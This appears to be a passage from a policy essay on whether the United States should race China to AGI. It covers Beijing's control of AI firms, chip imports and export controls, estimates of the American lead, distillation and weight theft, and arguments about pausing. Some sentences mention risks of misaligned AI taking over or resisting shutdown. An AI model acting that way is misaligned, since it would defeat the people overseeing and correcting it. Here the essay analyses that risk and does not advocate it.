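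Johnson and Yu disagree mainly about who decides what to build. Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, which Johnson cites, supports Yu on this point. Xi asked for an innovation system "led by enterprises" that would bring companies, universities and research institutes together. If he had wanted ministries to run AI research, he would probably have put them in charge.

The city of Beijing combines AI policy, free computing and state-backed research. Its 2023 measures on general AI called for open training datasets and platforms for evaluating models. The city gives companies in the technology park free computing worth tens of millions of dollars. According to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026), the city aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power in the second half of 2026, roughly what 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could supply. The state-backed Beijing Institute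 for General Artificial Intelligence does long-term research with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

Private companies train the models that most people use, and their ties to the state vary. DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund, Zhipu has raised money from several cities' investment funds, and Alibaba builds its own data centres.

Local governments also compete with each other. Yu describes provinces and cities bidding for talent and investing in industries Beijing favours. Luring a start-up from another province helps a city without adding to the national effort. Since 2022 the national "East Data, West Computing" scheme has steered data centres towards western provinces with cheap land and electricity, such as Guizhou and Gansu. This has spread China's computing power widely, whereas a single crash programme would need a lot of it in one place.

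### What the state spends

The largest state plan for AI computing is still a draft. China is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and at least 80 percent of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds.

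The data centres are part of "Six Networks", a programme worth about 7 trillion yuan. According to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*, the programme also covers water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipes and logistics, so only part of the 7 trillion yuan is AI spending.

Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the industry ministry set a target of raising the country's total AI computing capacity from 2,180 exaflops in June 2026 to 9,800 by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry also expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. Meeting the target requires capacity to grow by only about 40 percent a year, compared with 177 percent in the year to June 2026.

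The table sets these plans beside other common figures for Chinese and American spending.

| Amount | Who spends it | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $184 billion | Chinese state-guided investment funds | 2000–2023 | Investments in AI companies |
| About $295 billion (draft) | Mainly the Chinese state | Five years | Data centres |
| 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) | National total expected by the ministry | 2026–2030 | Data centres, networks and other information infrastructure |
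| 380 billion yuan (about $54 billion) | Alibaba | Three years from 2025 | Computing and AI infrastructure |
| $285 billion | American private investors | 2025 | Private AI investment |
| About $725 billion | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | AI infrastructure |

The $295 billion leaves out Alibaba, Tencent and every other private Chinese company, so its average of $59 billion a year over five years understates China's total spending. That average is a twelfth of what four American companies spend a year, but Chinese data centres also cost less because labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. A fairer comparison is between individual companies. Alibaba's pledge comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies plan to spend an average of $181 billion each in 2026.

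The $184 billion and the $285 billion are also hard to compare. The Chinese figure covers 24 years, stops before the recent boom and counts only state-guided funds, while the American one covers private money in a single year. Adding the Chinese rows together would probably count some data centres twice, once in the ministry's 3.8 trillion yuan and once in the draft plan.

The state could afford to spend more on AI, though not easily. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that China's main budget revenue fell in 2025, its first drop in over 30 years outside the pandemic. The combined deficit of central and local government reached a record 9 percent of GDP, and many local governments have large debts.

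Even so, the draft plan would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, not far below the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent in 1944. But the Manhattan Project had one purpose and one chain of command, while the Chinese data centres would serve hospitals, transport systems, city governments and any company that rented time on them.

### Chips

Beijing intervenes most directly in the supply of chips, by giving Chinese chipmakers customers and by limiting what companies can buy from Nvidia.

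Yu lists methods that help Chinese chipmakers, including procurement mandates, tax breaks, and informal guidance that state-linked data centres should move away from Nvidia. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a security review that opened the way to sales in sensitive sectors, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*. Chinese chipmakers now hold 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to an IDC estimate in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. State support doesn't account for all of that share, because American export controls had already shut out Nvidia's best products.

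The Chinese state has also limited purchases of Nvidia chips. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, and American officials cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, but none had received any by June 2026. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Trump said Beijing had refused the chips because "they want to develop their own".

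In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

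The first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In September the industry ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics chips they planned to buy and what for. It told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*.

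Late in 2026, Beijing was withholding approval for large imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, and about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 performs roughly one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If China's industry ministry also measures computing power in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips in Hong Kong would have increased the country's AI capacity by more than a quarter.

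This is strong evidence that Beijing can control a vital input, and fairly strong evidence that it isn't sprinting to AGI. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought coming second would be a disaster, would have little reason to leave those chips in a warehouse. The stockpile is much weaker evidence against a longer race. Chinese leaders may worry that Washington could cut off supplies again, or that the chips have security flaws, and buying fewer foreign chips now may give China a stronger chip industry in ten years.

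### Researchers and investors

The government has also tightened its control over people who work on AI, including employees of private companies:

- In March 2025 authorities advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. According to The Decoder, they were worried about data leaks, technology theft and poaching.
- By May 2026 top AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as by seniority.
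- On 1 July 2026 new rules on outbound investment took effect. They restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
- On 15 September 2026 State Council rules came into force that allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security". A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warns that officials can define the offences vaguely.
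- Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) summarises the report.

Most of the reports about individual companies rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover. Still, the reports show that Beijing regards private AI engineers as national assets, as it has long regarded nuclear scientists, but not that it tells the engineers what to work on.

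The limits may also backfire. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Many have already left China. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

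Beijing now requires approval before American investors can put money into major AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. This makes the companies more dependent on Chinese investors, including state funds.

### No sign of a single project

The Private Economy Promotion Law, which the standing committee of China's legislature adopted on 30 April 2025, is better evidence that leaders want private companies to do research than that they will leave those companies alone. It promises private companies equal access to markets and supports capable ones in leading major national research projects. But it also requires private business to follow the Party's leadership, and the travel limits and chip rules of 2026 came after it.

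In AI 2027, the Chinese state takes direct control of AI development by merging the leading AI companies and reserving a large share of the country's computing power for one AGI project. There has been no public report that Beijing has taken either step. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot still release rival models, and the state doesn't seem to decide how they train them. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Chinese leaders have pressed companies to use domestic chips but have put no similar pressure on their training methods. Several laboratories have been accused of distilling American models.

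The industry ministry's computing plan comes closest to an exception. According to Exame, the ministry wants clusters of up to 100,000 chips for the most ambitious projects, a size that very few companies, such as Microsoft, Meta and Google, can build today. A cluster that size could train a frontier model, even if Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's. But Exame does not name a project that would get such a cluster to itself, and the national network is meant to give many companies access to computing that is now scattered among regions.

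Johnson could reply that the state is building the means to take command of AI development later. By 2028 it hopes to have most of the new state-funded data centres connected and controlled by companies it owns. It has also had to identify the most important AI researchers in order to restrict their travel, and it could use the same list to staff a state laboratory. Centralising AI research would therefore be quicker in 2028 than it would have been in 2024. The government has other reasons for these measures, including scarce chips and the fear of losing technology to the United States, so they are better evidence of what China could do than of what it has decided to do.

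### The army

The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to move towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, make decisions and control unmanned weapons. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, Nishanth P lists the plan's priorities as AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, information networks and emerging technologies. The plan also aims to speed up the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces.

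The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports on the PLA's new plan but cites no contracts for military AI, which would show what the PLA is getting. It does report that corruption in PLA procurement helped drive Xi's purges of senior officers, and that the plan tightens control over budgets and purchasing. If officers have been buying the wrong things, or paying for equipment that doesn't work, the PLA may have made less progress than its official ambitions suggest. An exhibition at the technology park that Xi visited included chips designed for nuclear missiles alongside brain implants for paralysed patients. This shows that military and civilian developers work close together, but it is limited evidence about frontier models, which have little to do with missile chips.

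Intelligentised warfare does not require AGI. A drone has to recognise a vehicle and keep flying when its radio link fails, and a small specialised model can do both. General models are useful for planning and intelligence work, but the PLA could adapt ones that Chinese companies have already released. The PLA's demand for AI is therefore weak evidence of a race to AGI, though it is good evidence of military competition with the United States.

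If the PLA paid for very large training clusters, or hired frontier researchers to build a general model that no company was allowed to sell, that would be stronger evidence of state direction. It would suggest that the PLA wanted something the market wasn't going to provide.

### Whether Beijing can redirect companies at will

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the Communist Party has less control over companies than some Americans think. They reason that because the Party can punish any company, it can get any company to do what it wants.

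The Chinese state succeeded in directing the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. The start-up had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, but in the summer of 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it for $2 billion that December. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January 2026. In March they barred two of the founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

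On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus, which had already closed. Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (NPR, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). A person briefed on Beijing's thinking told the *Financial Times* that a completed deal was hard to undo and that the order was more of a warning. But by June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told users it was returning to independent operation (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

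Beijing had thus undone an American company's purchase of Manus, a business registered in Singapore. That took considerable control, but the government used it only to stop a sale. It did not take Manus over or give it a new product to build.

The state had less success directing DeepSeek. After the company trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, Chinese authorities reportedly pushed it to use domestic chips for its next model. DeepSeek tried Huawei's Ascend chips but had problems with unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes this account to industry reporting, so it is less certain than the Manus order, which the government announced itself. DeepSeek may have had more success with domestic chips later, since it reportedly relied on Huawei and Cambricon chips for V4. Still, in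 July 2026 officials included DeepSeek among the companies that could buy Nvidia H200s, which suggests they had accepted that domestic chips weren't yet good enough for everything.

DeepSeek apparently tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, as officials asked, but the chips were less reliable for training than Nvidia's. The government could forbid Meta's purchase, but it could not fix the chips by giving an order. Building AGI first would depend mostly on solving such technical problems, so the power to punish companies is less useful in a race than it might seem.

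That power would be more useful for enforcing a treaty such as Plan A, because stopping companies from training certain models is more like blocking a sale than inventing a chip.

Prohibitions are not fully effective either. Small quantities of H200s have entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to three people who spoke to CNA. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that the restrictions make chips scarce and that some companies will pay a great deal to get round them. Small-scale evasion does little harm to an import policy, but it would be a bigger problem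 for a treaty if one company could gradually collect enough chips for a large training run and hide them.

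## How large the American lead is and what a lead is worth

The third of the six premises is that China could overtake the United States. Whether it could depends on how far behind Chinese companies are and what keeps them there. The Chinese government can stop Alibaba from buying Nvidia chips, but it can't get a better model than Anthropic's just by ordering Alibaba to build one. The size of the lead also matters for safety, because it limits how long American companies could slow down and still be ahead.

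### Measuring the lead

Analysts can measure the lead by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting the months since an American model first did better. This requires a single scale for all models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

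Several others have estimated the size of the lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports on a 2026 test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* summarises test results for cyber tasks that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July. The newest figures are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November.

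| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
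| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models and the frontier, if limits on copying take effect | Up to 9 months |

Epoch's four-month figure measures the lag of open-weight models from any country, not the gap between the United States and China. The two gaps tend to be similar because the best open-weight models are usually Chinese and the best American models are closed. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. If Meta released the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would shrink without China getting any closer to the United States.

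Epoch also used a more lenient test for the open-weight estimate, counting an open model as caught up if it scores higher than the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data. The average lag would be six months if Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher. In the comparison between countries, a Chinese model has to come within one point of the American one. By that rule and Epoch's newer scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it was released in April 2026.

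The measured lag drops when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because four American companies had released newer models.

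The choice of test makes just as much difference. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 percent in autumn 2026, based on one benchmark, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. In November, Artificial Analysis gave the best Chinese model 47 points and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 percent. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores on that test have been rising.

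Developers' choice of tests can also make their models look better than they are. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to GPT-5.4, but CAISI's private tests put it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics. One explanation that doesn't involve cheating, given in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, is that many AI companies, including American ones, buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Their scores are real, but the models may be weaker at everything else.

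Private tests and unreleased American models suggest that the true gap is somewhat larger than public scores imply. CAISI also says the gap is widening, but The Decoder points out that the agency may have a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis found the gap roughly constant. In late 2026, the lead seems most likely to be six to nine months, though it could be as short as four months in some fields.

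### Following and overtaking

A company can be six months behind the leader because it copies the leader's work, or because it started later and does its own research. If the leader slows down, the copier slows down too, but the company doing its own research keeps going and can overtake.

Most Chinese laboratories have looked like fast followers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that explains how this is possible: each further gain at the frontier takes more computing and data than the last, while a follower can learn from models that already exist.

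A company that learns from released models can't reduce its lag below the time it takes to learn from them. One technology executive quoted by NDTV extrapolates from the shrinking lag that "soon there won't be a gap at all", which would be reasonable if Chinese companies made all their progress independently.

Kimi K3's success at web pages is one reason to think Chinese companies could overtake American ones, since Moonshot had no better American model to copy in that field. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives a longer-term reason, judging that China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything AI needs by itself, from raw materials to finished devices. Chinese companies could therefore pass American ones some day, but they have far less computing power and are unlikely to do so within a year or two unless the Americans stop.

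### Chips and rented computing

Chinese developers say their main constraint is computing power, and Chinese chips are still far behind American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT reaches 2 petaflops in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, while Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches 35. Huawei would need about 17 chips to match one of Nvidia's, and more in practice, because connecting them loses some of their speed.

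Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, which was due to take effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that share work count as one. A centre also needs permission if it later begins to serve such a company with chips it already has.

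The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would take about seven months to train a model as large as Kimi K2.5 and nearly seven years to train one on the scale of GPT-5. A company could still rent enough computing to serve customers or run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time.

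The rule is less strict than it may sound. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule requires licences for American chips rather than banning them. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide applications case by case. Existing arrangements have 90 days to comply. The licence requirement also exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Chips used for these systems can often train language models too, so inspectors would have to know what each customer was running.

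Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, and data centres in Asia reportedly have capacity they can't fill. These reports came within two weeks of the rule, so they probably reflect earlier enforcement, or data centre owners who anticipated the rule. The rule's effect on Chinese models will not be clear until companies have trained a new generation without rented chips.

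### Copying and theft

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It works best when those outputs include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it replies. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of distilling American models aggressively and maliciously. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes fraudulent accounts and proxy services that hide who is querying the models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

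American companies can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the chain of thought. Anthropic described new defences in October, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with such measures. But if Chinese laboratories fall further behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to these defences and how much to the chip rule, because the two came within a few weeks of each other.

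Distillation only works on a model that outsiders can use, but a thief who gets a model's weights, or trained parameters, has the model even if its developer never released it. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

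A stolen model is less useful to a country with few chips. The United States could run many more copies of the model than China could, and if AI systems were doing most AI research, it would soon have a better one. Export controls therefore protect part of the lead even if security fails. But they would not help much if a few copies of the stolen model could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into power grids.

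### Whether export controls slow China down

Supporters of export controls can point to China's capped computing power, which Rhodium Group says is substantially less than American companies have. Critics reply that the controls have pushed China to develop its own chips and to get more out of the ones it has. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits Chinese progress partly to researchers who adapt their models to domestic hardware, and thinks this could make the restrictions less effective. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, which would make the company less vulnerable to further American export controls.

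Both can be right, because the controls reduce China's computing power now and may increase it later. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 should care mostly about the next three years, when Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap, while someone who expects it in 2045 should worry more about China no longer needing anything the United States could withhold.

It is also unclear how much of China's push for self-reliance the controls caused. China's government wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and when Washington offered to sell it H200s, Beijing held most of them back. This suggests that relaxing the controls now would do little to revive China's dependence on Nvidia. But the original controls may still have strengthened the push, if Chinese leaders are refusing Nvidia's chips because Washington once cut China off.

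Controls can also provoke retaliation. Rhodium Group notes that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and could disrupt American manufacturing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule came out. Trump and Xi still had a friendly meeting two days later.

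### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that getting well ahead helps with safety. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage, put its researchers to work on safety, and still finish first. He says a country that is only just ahead can't do this without risking its lead.

Suppose an American company has built a model that worries its researchers, and the best Chinese laboratory is six months behind. The company stops developing more capable models while it studies this one. It wants to restart at least two months before the Chinese laboratory has an equally good model. How long it can pause depends on what the Chinese laboratory can copy or steal.

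| What happens during the pause | Month in which China has an equal model | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese laboratory continues at its usual pace | 6 | 4 months |
| It halves the time by copying the American model's outputs | 3 | 1 month |
| It steals the model after one month and needs another to get it running | 2 | None |
| It relied on new American releases for half its progress, and these stop | 12 | 10 months |

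These numbers are invented, but they show that security can matter more than the size of the lead. Even with a one-year lead, a theft in the first month would leave no time for a pause. An American company that intends to use its lead to pause should therefore improve its security first, and should probably not release the model it is worried about.

The last row matters for the argument against regulation. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive rules. His conclusion follows only if Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. Nobody has measured how much these laboratories depend on American releases, though a long gap between releases would provide some evidence.

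By nearly any estimate, the American lead is long enough to allow a short pause. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run is well within a four-month lead. But one company can't use the whole country's lead by itself, because OpenAI or Google could move ahead of it.

A deeper problem with racing now in order to slow down later is that the race for a lead uses up time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if a race doubles the speed of development, each new model replaces the previous one twice as quickly, and safety researchers have half as long to learn from it. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe as long as their AI's capability stays below the level they know how to handle. Tests that reveal danger are useful only if the developer can then stop, and Dung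 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think competition makes stopping harder.

Supporters of racing reasonably answer that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, which can also do some of the research. A month of study just before AGI might then be worth a year today. That favours saving the pause for late in development, but the leader would have to stop when it seems to have the most to lose by stopping. If AI had made research five times faster by then, a six-month pause would mean giving up two and a half years of progress at the present rate.

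### What the winner would do next

Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, grants that the United States could beat China to AGI by a year or two and asks what it would do then. The American success would show that AGI was possible, give away a good deal about how to build it, and convince Xi that he had made a terrible mistake. China would start its own crash programme. Gwern lists what the United States could do before it succeeded:

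- sabotage Chinese AI programmes with large-scale hacking
- persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, and bomb Chinese data centres
- share or license the technology to buy China off
- do nothing, and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth

Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the aggressive options. After 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow to keep it that way. Gwern thinks that plan might have worked but was never going to happen. He dismisses the suggestion that the AGIs would think of something, because any plan they found would probably be one the government had already refused to carry out.

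Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology. The United States could also use the year to repair its software and strengthen its defences against the weapons it expected China to build. But neither plan would permanently keep China from getting AGI, so the winner would have gained a stronger bargaining position and some time. Those gains could be worth having, but they are worth much less than permanent dominance and would justify taking much less risk.

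The case for racing is stronger if a short lead brings a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Epoch's data give an idea of the present gap. In early 2026, the best open and closed models were 8 points apart on average, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which nobody would expect to be enough for one country to conquer another.

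The gap could widen greatly if AI took over AI research and a small head start compounded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but say a key uncertainty is whether each improvement would make the next harder to find. Even then, they argue, turning better AI into military dominance might require building huge numbers of drones and other weapons, which takes factories and time. A rival that saw it was falling behind could also steal the model or attack the data centres.

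### When the prize makes the race more dangerous

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" that the assumptions used to justify the race are also reasons not to run it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a country about to lose the race would have good reason to attack before its rival finished. Developers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of what they built. If they kept control, whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters, so a government that raced to protect democracy could end up destroying it.

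Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only because it fears the other will. Reassurance and inspection can solve the problem, because neither government is tempted to cheat once it is sure the other will hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that better alignment techniques directly address only one of the dangers they list, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of AI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by finding submarines and missile launchers, which would make each side fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack. A race leaves legislatures and diplomats less time to deal with such dangers.

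These arguments are most persuasive if China might still choose not to race. If China is certain to race, the United States can't avoid the dangers of a race by holding back, and it could also lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do in that case, but they add that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance, which would count against racing even then. Even in a trust dilemma, where both governments would prefer restraint, they will race if each expects the other to.

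Someone who favours racing could also reject the assumption that both countries would be equally reckless. If American companies would take more care than Chinese ones with the same technology, an American victory reduces the chance of losing control of it, and slowing down could increase that chance. This argument depends on evidence about safety practices in both countries. It also gets weaker the faster the Americans go, since they have to give up some of that care to stay ahead.

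### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

Even if coming first brings great power, the case for an American lead depends on how differently the two countries would use that power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that an American lead serves the American national interest from the claim that it is better for the world. An American official may prefer an American lead for the first reason, just as a Chinese official may prefer a Chinese one, but would have to show the second to persuade someone in Brazil or Kenya.

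The best argument that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one is that Americans are better able to correct their government's mistakes. They can vote out a president and sue the government, and journalists can publish its secrets. Chinese citizens can do little of this, and the Communist Party already uses surveillance and censorship to prevent organised opposition. AI could monitor people more cheaply than police officers and informants do, which might make one-party rule permanent and easy to export. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. Andreessen Horowitz goes further and claims that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". Much of China's AI policy is about factories and hospitals, so population control is not its only aim, but the fear of automated repression doesn't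 depend on that.

People who think the difference is smaller often question whether the United States would stay democratic. Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A president with obedient AI would need them less, and might be able to ignore courts and elections. An American lead would then give power to whoever held office at the time, or to the head of an AI company, rather than to democratic institutions. The United States would still have a better chance of preventing this than China, which has no free elections or independent courts. How much better depends on whether Congress and the courts act before the technology arrives.

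Some also argue that the Party's obsession with keeping power would make it quick to shut down an AI that threatened its rule. If losing control of AI is the main danger, this would be an advantage. But officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, and a Chinese engineer who found a dangerous flaw could not safely go to the press, so the leaders might not learn of the threat.

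How much a lead matters also depends on whether it lasts. If China were six months ahead in AI, it would still face American nuclear weapons, and other countries could buy from either side. The United States would lose sales, influence and some military advantage, all of which it might recover. A Chinese lead that became permanent would be much worse.

A rough calculation shows how these judgements combine. Suppose a future in which AI stays under control and the United States leads is worth 1, one in which humans lose control is worth 0, and one in which AI stays under control and China leads is worth something in between. Suppose also that if the United States holds back, it has a 60 percent chance of leading and the risk of losing control is 10 percent, while if it races, its chance of leading is 90 percent and the risk is 20 percent. Racing is then the better choice for anyone who values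 the Chinese-led future at less than about 0.64. If racing raised the risk to 30 percent, the threshold would fall to about 0.31. At 40 percent, racing would be no better than holding back, even for someone who valued the Chinese-led future at 0.

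## What China's AI rules require and how far they address severe risk

The fourth premise is that China would take less care over AI safety than the United States. Since August 2023, companies in China have needed government clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, which American companies don't need at home. American opponents of regulation are therefore wrong about chatbots when they claim, as they often do, that Chinese companies face no comparable restrictions and so any American rule would handicap only Americans. But Chinese officials grant clearance mainly on the basis of what the chatbot writes about politics, sex and other people. They learn little from the process about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist an order to shut down.

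### Three meanings of 安全

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". The Georgetown centre CSET mostly used "safety" in its translation of China's national standard for generative AI, although the English title in the Chinese original uses "security".

Chinese officials use the word "safety" for three different aims. The first is to keep AI from producing content that the Communist Party bans, such as calls to overthrow the state. The second is to protect users and their data, for example from fraud, leaks of personal information or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The third is to prevent severe harm, either from someone misusing AI to cause a catastrophe or from humans losing control of it. Most of China's binding rules serve the first two aims, although an American who hears that China takes AI safety seriously will probably think of the third.

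### How a chatbot reaches the public

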